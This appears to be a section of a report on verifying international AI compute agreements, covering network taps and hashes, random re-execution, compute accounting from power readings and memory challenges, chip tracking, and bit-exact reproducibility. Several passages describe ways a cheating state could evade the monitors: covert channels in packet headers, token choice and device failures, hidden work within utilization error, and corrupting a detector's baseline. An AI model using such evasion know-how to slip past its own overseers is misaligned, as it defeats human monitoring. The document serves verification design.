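Country A can forge a training record more easily if it writes the whole record itself. Shavit's hashes inside the chips and the network devices that Baker and colleagues suggest would both give B evidence that A didn't write. Network devices have the practical advantage of not requiring changes to the chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya that MIRI published in June 2026, probably sets out the most complete plan for using them. Cankaya released the draft partly so that specialists would point out its mistakes.

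The plan assumes that A's chips can communicate with the outside world only through a few monitored cables. B collects a hash of everything that passes through them and can later ask A to explain any part of it. A then has to show that a permitted computation, run on the data that went in, gives exactly the data that came out. Cankaya's target is a system that states could install in existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on sale, for less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Harack and colleagues envisaged a timescale of years for their own scheme.

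### From a customer's question to a hash

Suppose a customer asks an AI company in country A to summarise a contract. The request goes to a group of a few hundred AI chips that run the model together and exchange intermediate results over very fast links. Cankaya does not monitor these links because doing so would be expensive and any delay would slow the model. The network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, goes on the slower link that carries requests in and answers out.

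The tap only hashes the contents of the traffic in groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data, and sends out the hashes. It doesn't detect where a request begins or ends, and the traffic also includes engineers' logins, file transfers and other customers' requests. Cankaya keeps the tap simple because it handles confidential data, which an attacker could steal by reprogramming the tap. A tap with fixed circuits and no software leaves almost nothing to reprogram. The tap doesn't send the time of each hash either, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, A and B each note when the hash arrives.

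A hash rarely covers exactly one answer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet holds one token, a word or piece of a word. If one customer's answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To explain that hash, A has to produce both answers. The parties would agree in advance how many packets each hash covers. Hashing every packet separately would produce an enormous number of hashes, while a single hash for a month's traffic would force A to reproduce a month's work to answer one challenge.

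Both sides store the hashes. A also keeps the data behind them, or enough information to recreate it byte for byte. Storing the data is simpler than recreating it, which takes special networking software because ordinary operating systems can split the same answer into packets differently each time. For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a year's outgoing traffic at 1,260 petabytes. That would fill 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. B's hashes would take up another 200 petabytes. Both storage estimates are deliberately high, since they assume that every token travels in its own packet with 200 bytes of formatting and gets its own hash.

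Finally, A writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which work. An entry might list hashes 5,001 to 5,040 as the answer to request 812. A would keep a detailed version that includes the tokens, and could give B a public one with only labels such as "answer" or "file download". The labels let B choose what kind of work to challenge, and B doesn't need to trust them because a later check will confirm or refute them. Without a manifest, B would have to challenge stretches of hashes long enough to contain complete files.

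Requests are harder to hide from the tap than from an ordinary log. If a company's researchers query an unapproved model over a tapped link, B holds hashes of the queries and can ask A to explain any of them. A could label them as customer requests, but the check would examine the data itself. A computation whose results never cross the link leaves no such trace. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their tap makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but doesn't directly prevent the work.

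### The challenge

Weeks later, B picks some hashes at random and sends the list over a one-way link to an evaluation environment, an isolated set of computers inside A's data centre. If the contract summary is among them, the check runs as follows:

1. A supplies the data behind the hash, the manifest entry and the details needed to repeat the work. These include the exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how A divided the work among chips and how many requests ran together.
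2. Computers trusted by A, by B and by a third party each hash the data, compare the result with the challenged hash, and reassemble the request and the answer.
3. Each runs the declared model on the request and checks that it gives the same answer.
4. Each then examines the work itself: whether it was inference or training, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the customer's purpose was allowed.
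5. The computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree.

If the computers find no violation, B might receive only the list of hashes it challenged. If they find one, the result could also identify the hashes of the suspicious data. The contract and the summary do not leave the building, even in encrypted form.

B can challenge a hash for as long as the two sides keep their records, and can recheck old records with better software. A would therefore have to anticipate tests that B hasn't invented yet. B also needs few checks. If 3,000 random checks found no failures, B could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the records are false, however many there are.

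### When a check fails

In the simplest case, A can't produce the data behind a hash, or produces data that doesn't match it. A then fails the challenge outright, because it was responsible for storing that data.

A result that doesn't reproduce is harder to interpret, because a faulty chip or a clerical error can look like cheating. Cankaya proposes that the parties investigate such cases.

The checking computers may also disagree. In that case no result leaves the environment, and the disagreement triggers an investigation. B could cause such failures on purpose, because its computer has examined A's secrets and could signal one bit to B by either failing or working normally. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on how many failures they will tolerate.

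The working paper leaves open what an investigation would involve, which is partly a political matter. It warns that the checks deter less if A knows that B will dismiss odd results as malfunctions, but that the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every software bug as a deliberate violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. The proposed remedy is to test the system for typical false alarms and agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a finding of either error or malice, but nobody has designed those steps yet.

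### Why both sides compute the hashes

A and B would each have reason to distrust a tap supplied by the other. A could use its own tap to send B the hashes of harmless traffic that never existed, and a tap from B would let a device built by a rival state handle A's customer data in readable form.

Cankaya doubts that anyone can build a single device that both sides would trust to record the data centre's work. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the tiny amounts of other elements mixed into its silicon. The circuit layout stays the same, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear powers could both trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

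Cankaya and colleagues use two untrusted devices instead. B's processor hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to B over an optical fibre. A splitter on the fibre gives A a copy of the signal. It can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope. A has the original traffic, so it computes the hashes on its own processor and compares them with the copy. If B's device adds anything to the message, the two sets of hashes won't match.

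B's device might still send a message through the timing of its signals or the properties of the light. A therefore installs a second device that receives the hashes and resends them with the timing smoothed out. B might worry that A's device changes the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of that device's output back to B's processor. Each side can check the other's electronics, and both have to trust only simple optical parts.

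A also worries that B might guess the data behind a hash. If a hash covers one token in a predictable wrapper, B can hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could guess almost any meaningful passage shorter than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together solves this.

B's main worry is that A will secretly send out the results of hidden work inside ordinary traffic. Every packet has a header with fields that the sender can partly choose, such as the port number that identifies a connection. A sender that chooses port 5000 for "0" and port 5001 for "1" transmits one secret bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The proposed device therefore overwrites these fields with random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing those numbers, each side commits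 to its own numbers before both reveal them, and the device combines the two sets.

The answers are a much larger leak. Checks that tolerate small rounding differences leave A some freedom in choosing each token. Cankaya and colleagues put this freedom at about 0.1 bits per token, based on earlier research. For 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Replaying the work exactly would largely prevent this leak. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that measures the leak instead. B's device records commitments to the encrypted traffic, and A has to show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs well. Better predictions leave less room for hidden messages.

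### Sampling instead of bisection

In Cankaya's procedure, A does the whole computation and B re-runs only a small random share. B has no results of its own to compare with A's for the rest, so the procedure does not narrow a dispute by halving it.

Inference also lacks the chain of steps that makes the search work. Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so an early error normally carries through to the final model. A false answer to one customer doesn't change the answer to the next, so B can't find it by looking at the end of the log. Cankaya cites Verde as an example of getting identical results on different chips, not for its search.

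Bisection could still help once a check has failed. It fits most naturally when the checking computers disagree, because A's and B's machines have done the same job and reached different results, like the providers in Canetti and colleagues' scheme. The third party's computer could act as referee and use Verde's search to find the operation where they differ.

For a single request, this would save hardly any computing, because a 1,000-token answer takes half a second of one chip's time at the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume. The benefit would be that investigators know which operation went wrong and on whose machine, though they would still have to find out whether the cause was a fault or sabotage.

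Bisection would help less when A's original answer doesn't reproduce. A could repeat the request while recording every operation, and if the new result differs from B's, bisection would find the first operation where the two computations differ. But if the new result matches B's and not the original, there is no differing operation to find. Either A described the work wrongly, or something went wrong the first time and left no record.

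The savings would be much larger for training. In the three-month run of a million steps on 10,000 chips, B might sample a stretch of 10,000 steps and get a result that doesn't match A's next checkpoint. A referee without bisection has to repeat the whole stretch, which occupies all 10,000 chips for about 22 hours. A referee using Verde's search needs one chip for about 13 minutes, although A and B have to re-run the stretch.

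The parties could also use bisection to compare their stored lists of hashes. B's hashes must leave a building that A controls, and some might not arrive. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign the root of a growing hash tree, so that B would notice a gap. If both sides keep this tree, they can find the first missing entry by working down from the root. Even in the pessimistic case of one hash per packet, with 6.3 quadrillion hashes a year, this takes about 53 comparisons.

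### Several data centres, and hidden ones

Cankaya also posted the draft online for comment. In the discussion under *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one reader asked whether the plan would rule out training a model across several data centres, since A could claim to be sending data to its second site while sending it to unmonitored computers. The reader suggested monitoring every site involved and requiring each hash that leaves one site to match a hash that arrives at another.

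Cankaya called training across several sites a tricky case, because the sites exchange huge amounts of data and the cables between them are hard to secure. The proposed workaround is to treat each site separately and record a random selection of its fibres, so that A can't predict which one B will record or when. Cankaya doesn't see the problem as an immediate obstacle, because he expects the very large data centres now planned to make such training unnecessary. But that forecast is about what developers will need, and a state that wanted to cheat might spread its training over several sites because it is harder to check.

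Even within one site, training is harder to monitor than inference. B would have to put a single boundary around the whole training cluster or tap the fast links between chips, probably recording only random samples. Cankaya would start by monitoring inference and rely on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

Another reader objected that the plan fails if a government and its companies can build a data centre that the other side doesn't know about. The parties would need, at the least, a way to track chips that both trust. Cankaya agreed that this is a very important problem, more political than technical, and that it has to be solved first. The taps can't rule out a hidden site, because every hash from 100 declared sites could reproduce perfectly while A trains a forbidden model at an undeclared one.

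Monitoring could also push work towards such sites. One reader argued that exact replay would require A to freeze or re-engineer its entire software stack, which would burden honest and dishonest work alike and give A a reason to move both elsewhere. Cankaya replied that inference software already usually gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

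The objection about false alarms is probably the most serious. Cankaya's argument for sampling is that A can't risk being caught even once, but that holds only if a positive result is convincing. Several checks have a definite answer, such as whether the data matches the hash or the model is on the approved list. But whether a customer used the model for a forbidden purpose is a matter of judgement, and the plan would leave much of it to AI systems acting as inspectors. Readers pointed out that these inspectors would raise many false alarms, and that a cheater could hide among those alarms until B learned to ignore them.

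### What exists so far

No one has built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues have written a specification for the gateway device and simulated in software the part that cleans packet headers. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They argue that existing hardware can close the gap. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans headers at full network speed, though only for an owner who trusts it. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about an eighth of one $4,000 chip could hash all the answers leaving a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. They expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

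The working paper lists many remaining problems, including what kind of alarm would be secure enough for cases where the processors in a tap disagree. Others are mundane but matter between rivals, such as how to install the taps and supply them with power.

Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It uses DiFR, a statistical test of whether an answer could have come from the declared model. DiFR tolerates small numerical differences, so it is less strict than the exact replay Cankaya proposes. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test bed of servers with Nvidia H100 chips inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to break the protections, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo described both projects in summer 2026 but gave no results for either.

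Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports that erasing a recent Nvidia system and proving that nothing remains would take about 24 hours, or about 43 minutes without its permanent storage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, covers a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype there for re-running inference, and Anjay Friedman of RAND led a session on how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely for later sampling. At the time, Amodo, Lucid and RAND were hiring people to build prototypes.

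## Could re-execution account for all the compute a party has used?

B can check that A's records are true by re-running a sample of them, but this doesn't show that the records are complete. To check that, B needs compute accounting, which compares the total work A declared with all the work A's chips did, much as an inspector compares a lorry driver's logbook with the odometer. AI chips have no usage meter that a rival could trust, so B has to estimate how much work they did.

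A could hide extra work on chips that B knows about or on chips that B has never heard of. Re-execution helps only with the known chips. The system is only about as good as its weakest check because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a cheater will go wherever it is least likely to be caught. B therefore has to cover both kinds of chips.

### From chips to a total

The most that a set of chips can do in a given time is easy to work out:

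capacity = number of chips × rated speed × time

Suppose A has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and B wants to account for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The capacity is 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ = 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real workloads never reach this, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilization is the share of the rated speed that they achieve. At 40% utilization, A's chips would have done about 10²⁵ FLOP. If A's declared workloads also total 10²⁵ FLOP, and B's sample confirms them, they account for all the compute expected at that utilization.

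They balance only if 40% is the right figure. If the chips really ran at 50%, they did 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and A's declaration leaves out 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is what 2,000 of the chips would do in the month at 50%. For 100,000 chips over a year, an error of ten percentage points would be about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the cap of 10²⁶ in the earlier example.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, and how much of it goes to training or inference, among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. The number of chips, their rated speeds and their hours of use can be established, but utilization is harder to determine. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the software. Large training runs commonly reach about 50%. B must also treat operations that chips repeat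 to save memory the same way on both sides of the comparison.

### Estimating how hard the chips worked

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to fill the gap. In the simplest, B assumes that A ran its declared work efficiently. B counts the hours for which each chip was active, for example with an electricity meter on the power supply of each server, and then calculates how many hours the declared work should have taken:

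chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per hour × utilization)

In the example, 10,000 chips ran for 720 hours, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If B assumes 40% utilization, the declared work accounts for all of them. If B assumes 50%, it accounts for only 5.8 million, and A must explain the other 1.4 million.

B has to assume high utilization, because otherwise A could run its work faster than B thinks possible and have chip time left over that B doesn't know about. But then an honest A that ran at 40% would appear to be hiding something. A may even have chosen the lower utilization, since answering customers quickly often requires running chips below their most efficient level. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilization that developers achieve in practice and helping A reach it, perhaps in return for payment. This would mean giving a rival engineering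 advice that makes its AI work cheaper.

Re-execution offers a more direct estimate. Cankaya argues that an exact replay can reveal more about how long the original took than a normal replay can. A normal replay gives the same answer whether the chips worked at full capacity or spent half their time on something else. The order in which chips add numbers depends on the software, the number of requests they handle together and how they share the work, and each order leaves slightly different rounding errors. Suppose A claims that it handled 64 requests at a time. If B reproduces the answer bit for bit with 64 requests but not with 8, the claim is probably true. B can then simulate how heavily the chips' memory and processors were used, and compare the result with the traffic that the network tap recorded. If that set-up produces 2,000 tokens a second on each chip, but the records show an average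 of 1,500, the chips had a quarter of their time free for other work.

Cankaya and colleagues conclude that, with enough replays, B can be confident that A had no time or computing power left for hidden work. This holds only if the chips were nearly always busy. Customers send fewer requests at night, and B can't tell from the network records whether a chip with no requests was idle or training a model. The only research on this kind of accounting that Cankaya's working paper lists is work by others that was then unpublished.

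### What power readings can rule out

A chip uses energy for every operation, so a power meter might provide the missing record of total compute. The meter sits outside the chip, where A's software can't alter the reading. In the second of Baker and colleagues' methods, B estimates the total number of operations by multiplying the energy used by the number of operations the chip can do per unit of energy.

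Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this method could miss even with a perfect meter. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the values themselves, where the chip fetches them from and the voltage. A controls all of these, and the meter shows only the total, so very different amounts of work can produce the same reading. The energy limit on hidden work has roughly this form:

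hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about the energy of the declared work + uncertainty about idle power and cooling) ÷ (least energy that a hidden operation can use)

Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The study's measure, β, is the smaller of these two limits as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format.

Kimpson and colleagues put β at 1.16 in the worst case, based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, so B couldn't rule out more hidden work than the machine's entire declared capacity. β can exceed 1 because hidden work could use a simpler number format in which the chip is faster. The worst case assumes that every unknown takes the value most favourable to A, which may not be possible on a real machine. But even a schedule that uses the same energy as honest work can hide at least 0.41 of the declared capacity.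 If that fraction applied to the 10,000 chips in the example, the hidden work would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as A declared in total.

Re-running the declared work narrows the uncertainty about its energy use. If B can see the conditions under which A's chips ran and repeats the work under the same conditions, it learns how much energy the work should have taken. With this and all the other restrictions the study considers, β falls to 0.059, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example. Re-execution can also help confirm that the declared work really ran, which the calculation assumes and a power meter can't confirm.

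Whether 6% is good enough depends on what A could do with that much compute. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests accounting for more than 95% of computation, so that a developer couldn't use more than 5% for secret reinforcement learning. The most favourable result for power readings falls just short of that, and an error of ten percentage points in utilization is twice the 5% margin.

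### Telling training from inference

B could also try to recognise the type of work the chips are doing instead of counting operations. In Baker and colleagues' third method, each type of work has a signature, such as a pattern of power use over time, and B counts the hours that show the signature of verified work. Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update, while inference follows a different pattern.

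In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify work from power readings if a state tried to disguise it. Later experiments partly support them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that two earlier teams trained classifiers on labelled examples and recognised training with 97% and 98% accuracy. Detection fell to 43% in one study and 48% in the other against some disguises the classifiers had not seen. The team with the 48% result raised detection to at least 98% by adding a test for the moment when training updates the weights.

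Kimpson tried the opposite approach, with a detector that learns only the permitted work and flags everything else. A probe clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip processed prompts, generated answers, sat idle or trained a model. The detector learned from the first three activities and flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

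These are strong results for a method that needs no examples of cheating, but they come from one chip running a small model of 168 million weights. Kimpson did not test a cheater who adapts the disguise to the detector. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm.

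The detector also depends on the quality of its recording of permitted work, which B has to make on A's chips. If B leaves out a permitted activity by mistake, the false alarms make the error obvious. When Kimpson left out idle time, the alarm sounded for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if A secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector learns to treat training as normal and later fails to flag it. B can test for this by running some training openly and checking that the alarm sounds, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

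A correct electrical signature would not establish A's total compute use either. Baker and colleagues warn that A might find a way to do its declared work in fewer hours while keeping the expected electrical pattern, and recommend investigating whether this is feasible.

### Asking a machine what is in its memory

Hidden work has to store its data somewhere, so B can also look for it by checking machines' memory. Cankaya proposes memory challenges, in which B sends a machine an unpredictable question about the contents of its memory and times the reply. If A says a certain model is loaded, B might ask for one small block of the model's weights. A server can read its own main memory in about 100 nanoseconds. Fetching the block from another server takes one or two microseconds, and reading it from the fastest disks takes several. A slow reply therefore suggests that the block was not in the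 machine's memory.

The same method can show that a machine has no room for anything undeclared. B fills the whole memory with random numbers, which A can't compress, and then asks for the numbers at random positions. If A had kept a hidden model in part of the memory, some of the numbers would be missing. Filling the memory also erases whatever was there before. A has to keep the weights and optimizer values between sessions to continue hidden training, so each wipe would destroy the training progress unless A had already copied them elsewhere. Network taps are meant to make such copying hard.

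A wipe gives B information about only one moment, and the chips can do nothing else while it runs. Amodo estimates that a full wipe takes about a day, so frequent wipes would use a lot of chip time. Smaller challenges during normal operation would use less, but Cankaya says the field still needs a procedure that covers enough kinds of data without interfering with A's permitted work.

Computer security researchers have already used similar timed memory checks on mobile devices, where malware that tries to survive the check has to move to slower storage, and the delay reveals it. For data centres, Cankaya's working paper of June 2026 mentions a project called *Computational accounting*, "to be published soon", that would fill all of a machine's memory with data from B and then challenge random positions against a deadline. The paper gives no results from the project. Cankaya also knows of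 no demonstration that a timing device on the network can distinguish one AI server's memory from its neighbour's.

### Chips that are not on the list

Every check so far starts from a known set of chips. If A has another 2,500 chips like those in the example and runs them at 40% utilization, they add 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, as much as the ten-point error in utilization. B will never find this extra compute by examining the declared data centres more closely.

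Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites, but the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to watch. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This could start immediately if governments granted access. Chips could also report their own location, for instance by exchanging timed messages with servers around the world, but this depends on security features inside the chip.

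With a register, inspectors could again check a random sample: 300 chips would give them a 95% chance of noticing if 1% had disappeared. But inspectors can only look for chips that are on the register, so A gains most from chips that were never registered. Baker and colleagues propose tracking samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few. Chips already in use are harder to cover, because B would have to reconstruct their history after the fact. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023 alone.

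People are another source of evidence, because a secret cluster needs builders, maintenance staff, suppliers of chips and electricity, and accountants, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues propose formal whistleblower programmes in which employees regularly visit an office that B has secured, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informant. They think such programmes would be relatively simple to set up, but they don't know how well the programmes would work against a government that divides up the work and chooses loyal workers.

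A could also split a forbidden run, doing part of it on unregistered chips and hiding the rest in the margin of error at a declared site. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest making each check sensitive enough to detect violations half as large as the one the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Declared work that is worth less than it seems

The accounts can also fail if B credits A with more chip-hours than the declared work took, because A can use the difference for hidden work. A might declare the same job twice, or submit code with calculations that contribute nothing to the result and that it never ran. A replay would still match the declared output, because it doesn't test whether producing that output required all of the declared computation.

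Baker and colleagues propose a check for each of these. B could look for near-identical jobs and allow only a few of them. It could use software or an AI model to search the code for unnecessary calculations, which they expect to be the hardest. It could also ask A for its intermediate results, which are harder to supply without running the whole model.

Honest but inefficient work raises a similar problem. Engineers often write inefficient code, and B would find it hard to distinguish that from padding. If B gives credit only for the hours an efficient version would need, A gains nothing by padding, but an honest developer with inefficient software can't account for all its hours.

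The accounting must also cover chips that run climate models or other scientific programs. A could move such work to ordinary processors, or the two sides could agree on a separate way to check it. Baker and colleagues also suggest open inspection of non-sensitive programs.

### What a FLOP total says about capability

Even a perfect total would become less useful over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the FLOP needed for a given capability halved every year. In three years, the 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that a ten-point error could hide today would be enough to train a model that takes 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP now, which is twice what A declared for the whole month. The number of chips is growing too, so the same percentage error could hide more FLOP each year.

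Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring chips from outside is best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a small undeclared share would not matter much. They don't expect any limit set at a fixed amount of compute to hold indefinitely. It would be meant to keep the newest capabilities under observation long enough for states to prepare defences. States that needed more time could also limit chip manufacturing, at considerable cost.

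Cankaya doubts that compute totals are enough even now. An agreement might require governments to approve each model before use and forbid certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns, and total FLOP is little help in checking either rule. Running an approved model for a forbidden purpose may need no unusual amount of compute. The working paper therefore treats accounting as a supporting check and relies mainly on records detailed enough to identify every pass through a model.

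## Can the same computation be reproduced exactly on different hardware?

B can draw firm conclusions from replaying A's work only if an honest replay gives the same bits as the original, and on AI chips it often doesn't. Computers round the result of every addition, so a total depends on the order of the additions, which differs between chips.

### Why the order of addition matters

A calculator that keeps only three digits gives different totals for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4, depending on which addition it does first, even though it rounds each result correctly. For (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, it gets 100.4 after each addition and rounds it to 100. For 100 + (0.4 + 0.4), it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

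AI chips have the same problem, although they keep more digits. The 32-bit number format holds about seven, and the 16-bit formats common in training hold two or three. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* gives an example in which adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and rounding the total to 16 bits produces 23.390625 in one order and 23.375 in another.

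Each number in a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, often thousands, which a chip splits among many small circuits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that the smallest of these circuits in an Nvidia A100 adds eight products at a time. Other chips may group the products differently, and software decides how to combine the groups. Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials with built-in tables, which differ between designs. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent texts, also measured small differences in results between the two main families of ordinary processors, x86 and ARM.

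Even a single chip can give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025), attributes this to changes in batch size, not to chance variation in which part of the chip finishes first, as many people had assumed. Servers process several requests together, and the number in each batch changes with demand. This changes the shapes of the matrices and therefore the order of addition. In one test, the same prompt run 1,000 times on one model produced 80 different answers, although the model was set always to choose the likeliest token.

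Most users never notice these differences, but they would break a dispute game, because changing one bit gives a completely different hash. If A and B used different chips, their records could start to differ at the first large matrix multiplication, and the search would find a disputed operation that both had done honestly. A referee who repeated that operation would side with whichever party used the same kind of chip as the referee.

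The differences grow during training because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. In 2024 experiments by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, three types of Nvidia chip produced different models from the same data, software version and random seed, even with the software's reproducibility settings switched on. Rival states can't easily avoid this by agreeing on one chip, because each may prefer its own manufacturers, and B would have reason to distrust a checking computer built on A's chips.

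### Making every chip add in the same order

RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, fixes the order of additions in advance. In a matrix multiplication, it adds the products for each entry of the result strictly from first to last. The entries don't affect each other, so the chip can still compute many at once and in any order, but it can't speed up a single sum by splitting it among several circuits.

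The team compared RepOps with PyTorch, the standard software for AI research. The extra time depended heavily on the model and the chip:

| Model | Nvidia chip | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion weights) | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
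| Llama (1 billion weights) | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion weights) | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The slowdown is smaller for large matrices than for small ones, because large matrices have enough separate entries to keep the chip's circuits busy. In the benchmarks, large matrix multiplications alone take about 35% longer on a T4 and 60–70% longer on an RTX 3090, although the figure in the paper's introduction is less than 30%. Even the smallest training slowdown in the table, 67%, would stretch a three-month run to five months unless A bought more chips.

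These figures probably understate the slowdown for a developer of large models. RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers, because chips follow the common arithmetic standard, IEEE 754, more consistently in 32 bits than in 16. The PyTorch runs also used 32-bit numbers, so the table leaves out the speed a developer would lose by giving up a faster 16-bit format.

RepOps also guaranteed identical results only when each party ran the whole program on one chip. Large models need many chips, which repeatedly add up their partial results, so the software would also have to fix the order of those additions. Gensyn's later OPEN-1B run did this on 48 chips, with the roughly fivefold slowdown already mentioned. A public demonstration reproduces some Llama models on both a graphics chip and an ordinary processor, but all four chips in the benchmarks came from Nvidia. Arun and colleagues have not shown that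 rival states could get identical results using AI chips from different companies.

### The earlier method of logging how numbers were rounded

The 2024 method of Srivastava, Arora and Boneh lets each chip add numbers in its own order, then rounds away the differences. The trainer computes in 64 bits and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the model. The chips usually disagree only in the last few digits, so rounding normally gives the same number on each chip.

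Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose the parties round to whole numbers, and A's chip gets 2.4999 while B's gets 2.5001. A rounds down to 2 and B rounds up to 3. To prevent this, A records that it rounded down, and B rounds down too. But B can't copy every decision, because if A gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, while B gets 2.9999, copying "down" would give B 2. A therefore records a direction only for results near a boundary and marks the rest "ignore".

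The method worked for every pairing of the three Nvidia chips, both when training an image model with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's replay took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log took up about 18 megabytes per step even after compression, or 18 terabytes over a million steps. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the recorded decisions in each step, but the trainer couldn't tell in advance which ones.

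Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra digits, and that the method requires more precise arithmetic while developers are moving to less precise formats. The log also gives A some influence over the result. If A knew which chip B would use, it could work out which results B would copy, try different rounding decisions, and choose the model it liked best. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh think A would gain little from this, because every model it could choose would still come from the declared data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

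### Recording the conditions instead of changing them

For inference, Cankaya starts from the observation that a chip's rounding errors are mostly not random. The same chip, software and batch size give the same errors each time. A could therefore keep its normal, fast software and record the conditions under which it ran, and B could recreate them. The record needs five things:

- the type of chip
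- the exact weights, in the number format that A used
- how A divided the work among its chips
- the versions of the software, including any custom code
- the number of requests in the batch each time the model ran

The first four rarely change while a model is in service. The fifth adds one whole number per pass through the model. If a server reads new prompts and continues old answers in the same pass, A also has to record each request's stage and length.

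Cankaya tested whether results could be reproduced exactly with two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, mostly on prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs under the same conditions matched bit for bit without any special settings, as did runs on separate A100 cards rented from two cloud companies. Some models whose weights had been compressed to whole numbers did not always match, because the software sometimes let many parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finished. Switching one of these models to another version of the code fixed the problem.

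B doesn't need A's type of chip to repeat the work. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia chips (the A100, H100, L40 and L40S). In tests of the two main building blocks of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the program matched the real chips bit for bit, including on 71 million intermediate values in the attention block at a length of 4,000 tokens. Cankaya also validated a complete pass through the model.

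This makes exact replay between different kinds of computers look much more practical, but the emulator covers only Nvidia chips. Other researchers have measured how some AMD chips add numbers. The emulator also can't yet reproduce the secret routines that Nvidia's own software sometimes uses on the H100 for texts of fewer than 250 tokens.

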